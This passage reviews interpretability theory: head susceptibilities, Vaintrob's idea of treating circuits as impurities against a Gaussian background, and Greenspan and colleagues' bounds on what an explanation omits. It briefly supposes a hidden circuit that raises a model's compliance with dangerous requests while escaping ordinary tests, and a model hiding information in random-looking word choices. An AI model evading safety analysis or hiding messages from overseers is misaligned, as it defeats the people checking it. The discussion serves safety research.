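Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Structural inference*, on a language model with 3 million parameters. They calculated each head's susceptibilities, which measure how it responds to shifts towards particular kinds of text, such as computer code and legal writing, and arranged the results in a table. The main patterns in the table separated induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from heads that predict common short phrases. The method thus recovered a known division of labour without anyone specifying it. *Embryology of a Language Model*,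 whose maps of four seeds had nearly the same layout, also used susceptibilities, and found a previously undescribed structure that responds to runs of spaces.

These results are about particular trained networks, and cumulant propagation has not yet produced any of that kind. But the networks are tiny, and the values depend on b, γ and the sampler settings, so comparisons between heads are safer than absolute numbers. A susceptibility also shows that a head matters for some kind of text, but not which calculation the head performs.

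The local ensemble is a poor way to find rare failures that researchers don't already know to look for. If a behaviour adds 5 to the loss on one input in 10 million, it raises the average loss by 0.0000005. With b = 10,000, a copy that has the behaviour is only about 0.5% less probable than an otherwise identical copy without it. A researcher who has examples of the failure can do much better by using them as the new data and looking for the heads that respond.

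### Circuits as impurities in a metal

Dmitry Vaintrob has proposed splitting a network into a part that researchers describe exactly and a part that they treat statistically. He made the proposal in the discussion below *Renormalization Redux*, in reply to a reader who doubted that field theory could deal with specialized parts.

The reader imagined a record of all the chemistry in a tiger's body, divided into small cubes whose positions have been shuffled, and asked how the approach could be used to predict the tiger's behavior. A physicist could calculate the tiger's temperature and other overall averages, but the reader questioned whether the theory would also let the physicist discover that the tiger has different kinds of cells and tissues, and put the animal back together. The reader suspected that the approach assumes trained networks are much more uniform than animals, but also doubted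 that any existing interpretability method would get far with the tiger.

Vaintrob replied that he does not want to assume uniformity, and that physicists have a good record with materials that are not uniform. A pure metal is a regular lattice of atoms, and physicists can describe its large-scale behaviour with a few measured parameters. Real materials also contain impurities, which physicists can treat as random noise when describing the material from far away. Close to an impurity, they can do better by describing the nearest few individually and averaging only over the distant ones.

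For a network, the corresponding description of one output would be

f(x) = g₁(x) + … + g_m(x) + B(x),

where g₁ to g_m are the contributions of the few circuits that matter for the behaviour in question and B is a random background that stands for all the others. The circuits belong to the particular network, and field theory supplies only the statistics of B.

Researchers usually judge an explanation by how much of the network's performance it reproduces. As a modest first step, Vaintrob suggests that they also model the part it fails to reproduce as nearly Gaussian, which means assuming that this part contains no pattern beyond simple correlations. If the assumption fails, the explanation has missed something.

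A made-up refusal score shows the appeal and the risk of treating the background as Gaussian. Suppose the known circuits give a score of 2 on dangerous requests, the background has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model complies when the total is negative. If the background is Gaussian, the model complies with about 3 dangerous requests in 100,000. Now suppose the background also contains an unidentified circuit that subtracts 3 on one request in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about four times as high, but the circuit increases the variance of the background by less than 0.4%, so a test on ordinary requests could easily miss it.

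The fewer impurities a network has, the better the reply answers the tiger objection. The method suits a network in which a few circuits dominate each behaviour and the rest are numerous and individually weak. Liu and Tegmark's wide networks contain many copies of one small mechanism, and this redundancy makes a statistical background plausible. Nearly everything in a tiger is specialized, so hardly anything would be left for the background. Nobody has shown whether a large language model is more like these wide networks or more like the tiger.

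The proposal also leaves the search for circuits to ordinary interpretability. In a metal, the important impurities are the nearest ones, but a network has no obvious equivalent of distance. The evidence so far comes from much simpler problems. *Renormalization Redux* mentions promising results from applying renormalization to networks that classify handwritten digits, and warns that these results are unlikely to carry over to tasks that require richer learning, because Gaussian methods happen to be enough for digits.

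### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

Scale-aware interpretability is a broader programme whose research agenda Vaintrob co-wrote with many others. Greenspan and colleagues want to bound the harm that omitted detail can do, instead of assuming that it is harmless noise.

Their model is renormalization, which repeats two steps. The first averages over the finest details of a system, and the second rescales what is left so that the new description still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Physicists call a quantity relevant if its influence grows over many repetitions and irrelevant if its influence shrinks.

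For a network, the method would take a set of features, a rule for ordering them from coarse to fine, a chosen observable and an acceptable error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they affect the observable, and an upper bound on the influence of everything it dropped. This relies on a property that Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales.

A simple case shows what such a limit involves. Suppose an observable X is a weighted sum of the activities in one layer, and v is the part of the weights that acts on the dropped directions. If a disturbance δ is confined to those directions, then

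|change in X| ≤ |v| · |δ|.

With |v| = 0.02 and |δ| at most 5, no disturbance can change X by more than 0.1, however cleverly someone chooses it.

The effect of a disturbance is harder to bound when further layers lie between it and the observable. If each of 20 layers can double the disturbance, the only safe bound is about a million times its original size, which is too loose to be useful. If each layer shrinks it by at least 10%, the final effect is at most about 12% of the original. A useful guarantee therefore requires the dropped details to be irrelevant in the physicist's sense, meaning that their influence fades from one step to the next.

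Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that this holds for real networks. They consider a weaker, probabilistic bound achievable, but would prefer a strict one that covers every possible disturbance. They expect rigorous results first in toy models. For larger networks, they suggest disturbing the low-variance directions and checking that the observable hardly changes. This check is useful, but it is another form of sampling, so an untested disturbance could still be harmful.

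It's also unclear what should count as coarse and fine. In a physical system, the scale is usually distance or energy. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for networks, including the amount of context a feature depends on and the size of a kernel's eigenvalues, and suspect that the right scale combines several of them. Existing tools already impose their own scales. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a feature for "scientist" may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, but the network itself may not organize scientists this way.

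A detail can also look unimportant and still control the outcome. Physicists call such a quantity dangerously irrelevant, and Greenspan and colleagues list this among the ways their approach could fail. For example, a language model might hide information in word choices that look random, and an analysis that treated those choices as noise would discard the information a safety team wanted to find.

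The agenda calls for a toy model and a general tool, neither of which exists yet. The toy model would be trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, so that researchers could see how features combine at different scales. The tool would extract such a hierarchy from a real model, as sparse autoencoders now extract lists of features. Greenspan and colleagues concede that the tool might need too much compute for the largest models and that guarantees proved in ideal cases might weaken in practice.

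### What average-case theory can contribute

Simon and colleagues, who want theory to predict average behaviour, doubt that mathematics of this kind can explain what a network's features mean. Their example is that it is hard to write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

Simon and colleagues think theory can help interpretability by testing its assumptions. Researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of the network, that each feature is active on few inputs, and that complex mechanisms are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues hope to derive from the data and the training process when each assumption holds. They also want theory to explain how mechanisms form during training, much as evolution explains anatomy. Interpretability has already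 helped theory. Its researchers discovered induction heads and the circular representations used in modular addition, and theorists then built mathematical models of both.

This division of labour is compatible with scale-aware interpretability, and Simon and colleagues cite its agenda as one of several calls for firmer foundations. The two programmes differ in their standards for success. Simon and colleagues would be satisfied with a law that correctly predicts how sparse features are in most networks, and interpretability researchers could use it to choose tools that are likely to work. Greenspan and colleagues need a bound that holds for the particular model about to be released. Researchers could use an average-case law to choose which details to drop, but they would still have to calculate from that model's own weights how much damage dropping them could do.
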